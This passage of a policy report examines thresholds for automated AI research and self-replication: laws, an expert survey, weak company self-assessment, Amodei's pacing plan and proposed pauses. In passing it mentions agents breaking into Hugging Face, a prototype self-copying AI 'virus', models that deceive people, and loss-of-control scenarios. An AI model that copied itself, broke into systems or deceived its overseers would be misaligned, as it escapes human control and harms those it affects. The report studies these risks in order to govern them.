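GPT-6 Astra shows how much the two kinds of rule can differ. OpenAI considers the model able to attack many well-protected systems without human help, and released it with extra safeguards. If those attacks could cause serious financial losses, the model would cross the scientists' red line on cyberattacks, regardless of how good the safeguards were.

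The line on self-improvement is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as meaningful human approval, as Clymer and colleagues point out. One manager could approve a six-month project in which agents design and train a new model. The scientists also require human assistance, so a signature alone would not suffice, but they do not specify how much assistance is enough. Self-copying raises the same problem. The University of Toronto's prototype virus spreads without anyone approving each copy, although its makers approved the experiment.

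### Thresholds in law

The main legal thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easier to measure than the model's abilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds thresholds based on ability. Signatories have to define tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not reached, and describe the safeguards for each. They decide where each tier begins, but they have to estimate when their models will reach the next one. Loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess, and the abilities they should consider include self-replication and automating AI research.

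California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. The law does not set the level of ability at which safeguards must start, and a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

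These laws give companies' voluntary thresholds some legal force, but none of them specifies how much automation of AI research is too much.

### What 166 experts wanted

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 166 took part.

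| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the process of setting thresholds | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold and its developer lacks adequate safeguards, the developer should pause | 0.83 |
| Some thresholds should depend on training compute | 0.28 |
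| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted panels of governments, companies, researchers and affected people to set thresholds. Current practice is closer to the option they liked least.

They disagreed most about training compute. Supporters said it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Critics said it is a poor guide to risk, and that a number written into law goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute. They broadly agreed, though, that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They also disagreed about whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development.

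Respondents from private companies were less supportive of the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Their average rating was 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. Only about a fifth of those who named their sector worked in the private sector, so the private-sector average comes from a small group.

The survey probably overstates support for thresholds because it had no question about whether they are a good idea. Some participants raised doubts about that themselves. The experts also tended to agree that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which abilities, and a more precise threshold would not solve that problem.

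### Weak tests and self-assessment

Words such as "dramatic" let a company decide that it has not yet reached its threshold. Anthropic has replaced the word with a number, but it still has to judge whether automation "plausibly" caused a doubling and whether further acceleration is likely. Karnofsky defends imprecise tripwires on the grounds that companies are building more capable systems now. Waiting for thorough research before writing any commitments might take years, he argues, and by then the risks could be harder to prevent. This is a good reason to start with rough thresholds, but it becomes weaker when a company is so close to one that the wording determines whether it has crossed it.

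Tests can also become too easy. hugobowne's *RSP Evaluations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's tests of automated AI research. On one task, it made a piece of code run 399 times as fast. Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace its researchers, especially the senior ones, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The tests no longer give the reassurance they did when models failed them, but passing them does not establish that a model can do a researcher's whole job.

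Models can still improve on other tests, but the results are hard to interpret. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 50.3%, and an unreleased model 62.8%. The scores don't directly measure the share of a researcher's job that a model could do. Karnofsky acknowledges that testing some research tasks properly could take months and a lot of computing power. He suggests also tracking whether AI progress is accelerating, which is what Anthropic's threshold now mostly depends on.

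Companies mostly judge their own results, and their reasoning can be poor even when the conclusion is right. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found the company's evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

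Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A revision can improve a vague definition, but it can also make it easier to avoid crossing an inconvenient threshold, and the company bound by the threshold decides which revisions to make.

Outsiders cannot properly check Anthropic's November decision either. The decision depends on forecasts, and METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the models or specify how much acceleration the company expects, and found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A fuller account may follow. In an early November statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report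 within weeks on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

Defenders can reply that a published threshold at least gives critics something to check. METR could compare Anthropic's private data with the company's definition and disagree with its public assessment, and Cotra could do the same using METR's findings. Neither could have done so if Anthropic had promised only to be careful. But such checks work much better when a company gives reviewers its data, and Anthropic can still decide what the reviewers publish.

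### When change is gradual

An if-then rule works best when people can see the ability coming and have time to prepare. If AI speeds up research gradually, a company may notice the acceleration only afterwards. Anthropic warned investors of this on 26 October. A week later, Zinner reports, it added that it had already failed to identify one significant acceleration until after it happened.

Setting the threshold lower does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the threshold is the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress, a contribution of 100%, and that AI's contribution doubles every six months. Two years earlier, when work on the slowest safeguards would have to begin, the contribution would be only about 6%, which no existing measure could reliably distinguish from noise. The company would have to act on a forecast, as Anthropic's policy allows, and forecasts are harder for outsiders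 to check than measurements.

Duties could instead increase gradually. Clymer and colleagues want companies to strengthen their control and security measures as they automate more research. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

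In March 2025, Anthropic's policy also had separate levels for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. The current policy has a single threshold, but Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones with less demanding duties.

Suppose a regulator required an outside audit once AI led a quarter of a company's research, more frequent audits at half, and permanent inspectors at three-quarters. A company that put its share at 24% when it was really 26% would delay the first audit, but not every safeguard. The measurement would still matter, because a company could stay below the next step by reclassifying tasks, and it would need to reclassify only a few at a time.

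Gradual duties also depend on people being able to learn from small failures and correct them. That expectation is reasonable for many mistakes inside a company, but much less so for a self-improving system that has copied itself onto computers its developer does not control. A rule against such copying therefore has to take effect well before systems are able to do it.

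## What governments and companies can do while the date is disputed

Governments have to choose an AI policy before anyone knows whether AI will cross the autonomy threshold in 2027, in 2100 or never. Waiting for more evidence is also a policy, because companies keep building AI in the meantime.

| | Crossing in 2027 or 2028 | Crossing around 2100 | No crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits now | People gain time to make AI safer, if they use it well | Benefits arrive late, and the limits may lapse long before anyone needs them | Benefits arrive late and people gain little in return |
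| No limits until the evidence is clear | Rules may come too late to prevent permanent damage | Governments have decades to respond | AI still causes ordinary harms, but strict limits would have been a mistake |

Acting too late if the crossing comes early is the worst of these mistakes, because a legislature can repeal a strict law but may not be able to undo a loss of control. Acting too early also does some permanent harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long delay to medical AI would mean more deaths like that.

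How much a government or company should spend on protection depends on how likely it thinks the harm is. Suppose AI might cross the threshold next year, before people are prepared, and a measure would halve the resulting harm. Someone who thinks this has a 10% chance of happening should spend up to 5% of what the harm would cost, while someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% should spend only up to 0.05%. Both should accept the measure if its price is 0.01% of the cost of the harm, but only the first should accept it at 1%. People can therefore disagree about the date by decades and still agree on cheap measures. This method doesn't work if the harm is human extinction, because even a tiny probability then seems to justify almost any cost, and nobody can estimate tiny probabilities reliably.

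Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than we would have if AI crosses the threshold in 2027, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback for a later date.

### Measures that help at any date

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue that the United States should now take "low-regret" measures, which would have little downside if the risks prove overblown. Outside evaluators, incident reporting and better security mostly fit that description. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not automated AI research, and a good reporting system would help prevent similar break-ins even if AI never automates that research. Better security protects against human thieves as well as AI systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues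 in its internal systems.

People who agree on little else already support outside evaluation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included internal and external safety auditors. The White House's AI task force has since told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is less certain how much the auditors will see. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies promised evaluators the same access as employees but have held some of it back, partly to protect their intellectual property.

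Which incidents companies must report depends heavily on a law's definitions. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order them to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

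Governments can also prepare to slow AI development without slowing it yet. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter in full. These tools would take time to build, so even someone who thinks AI is 20 years from crossing the threshold could support starting now. Opponents can reasonably worry that a government with such tools would find reasons to use them.

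### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Measures that slow development have greater drawbacks, so the case for them depends much more on the date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that companies improve their models more slowly, without halting. Under his plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them. AI companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, for which they might need antitrust exemptions. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

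Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show these behaviours, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. This argument assumes that today's models resemble the ones that will be dangerous. If crossing the autonomy threshold requires a new architecture, as LeCun's view suggests, a slowdown now could be premature for the same reason as one in 2023.

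On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Companies should assess the risks of each new frontier model before they train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders should test the models.
- Evaluators inside the companies should have roughly the access that employees have.
- Companies should wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
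- The government should be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth is meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the whole job.

Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if progress is too slow. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety research.

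#### How much time this buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

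The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the wait started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. The first milestone moves by roughly the length of the wait, as expected if researchers had to work with models that were a few weeks or months older. These estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a forecasting model whose predicted dates have moved by years.

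Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's figure of two to three days, because a company can give up a good part of its lead over a rival while barely changing when somebody builds dangerous AI.

Outsiders also cannot check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies' ad hoc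 decisions.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
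| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Distinctive feature | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill and the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill is still a discussion draft. Maloy, its only Republican backer, says companies should show they have prepared properly before releasing powerful systems widely (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release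 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects automated AI research and weeks before Clark's median. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, which makes it the most important part of the bill for people who expect AI to cross the threshold in 2027. For people who expect the crossing in the 2040s, 18 months is a reasonable time to write good rules.

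Passing any of these bills would be difficult, even though Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House if everyone votes. Companies may also push for weaker rules than they defend in public. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked bill Anthropic had been circulating was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

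### Proposals for a pause or a ban

Lifland agrees with much of Amodei's plan but thinks it would gain far too little time. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slowdown. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so a unilateral US pause could use up that lead long before the safety work was done.

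The project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes one possible agreement, in which the two countries stop frontier research for a couple of years and check each other's compliance. A columnist in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* finds the plan politically far-fetched, but argues that a pause would do less harm than people assume because businesses could spend years putting existing AI to use. This is plausible for office software, but less so for diseases that need a more capable model to cure. An international agreement to postpone superintelligence was also proposed at IASEAI 2026, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

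Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have suggested "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it.

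Aguirre's proposal would restrict developers less than a general halt, since they could keep making AI more capable as long as no system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence. But regulators would have to monitor how companies connect and deploy their models as well as how they train them.

A permanent ban, unlike a pause, does not require guessing the right year. If AI can never cross the threshold, a well-drafted ban does little harm by itself, because it forbids something nobody can build. But regulators do not know how close a given training run will come to superintelligence, so to leave a margin of safety they would have to forbid many runs that would have produced only useful tools.

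### The case against restrictions

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". AP reports that he regards the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market, and has encouraged companies to police themselves. The Chinese newspaper Global Times also attacked the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Each government is therefore likely to think a slowdown would help the other, which is a serious obstacle to any agreement between them.

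Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, says he opposes meaningful federal regulation of his business. Nvidia would lose sales if companies bought fewer chips for training, or if three export-control bills that Amodei supports became law. Huang did sign the September accord, so he does not oppose voluntary audits.

The best arguments against restrictions do not depend on anyone's commercial interests. The harms of a slowdown begin immediately, while its benefits depend on forecasts that differ by decades and have often been wrong. Restrictions are also hard to write and could protect the leading companies from new competitors. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. The podcast also discusses the harm an 18-month pause would do to the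 search for cancer cures.

In response to the investor David Sacks, it considers the alternative of product liability, under which courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. Liability requires no forecast because it works at any date. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter the largest disasters. Amodei also thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety and wants regulation too, and Mowshowitz agrees.

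Opponents of early restrictions can also say that governments should wait for clearer signs of danger. That would be the best policy if the signs came early enough. But Anthropic noticed one acceleration in its own research only after it had happened, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it.

### Policies for each view of the threshold

People who expect automated research to set off an intelligence explosion within a few years have the strongest reason to support waiting periods and limits on AI research. Those who expect one in the 2050s could prepare these measures now and use them later, if someone keeps measuring the pace of AI research.

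A pause on new models would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because people could still lose control by handing decisions to existing AI. Rules that keep people in important decisions, such as the minimum human share that Moon and Boudreaux suggest, address this danger more directly. These rules would cost money whenever they were in force, because organisations would have to keep paying people for work that AI could do more cheaply.

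Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not think there is a threshold to cross, favour resilience, or making society better able to withstand harm from any source. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a criminal or an AI agent carried it out. They also want governments to build technical expertise, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. Most of these measures are worthwhile whether or not there is a threshold, so people who expect AI to cross one in 2027 can support them too, though they will not think them sufficient.

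The two sides disagree over who should have powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure, and they support openly available models partly because these spread power and help defenders. People who expect a dangerous threshold soon want developers to guard their best models closely, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Better security for a company's own systems is worth having in either case, but a law requiring every developer to keep its weights secret would be a mistake if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.
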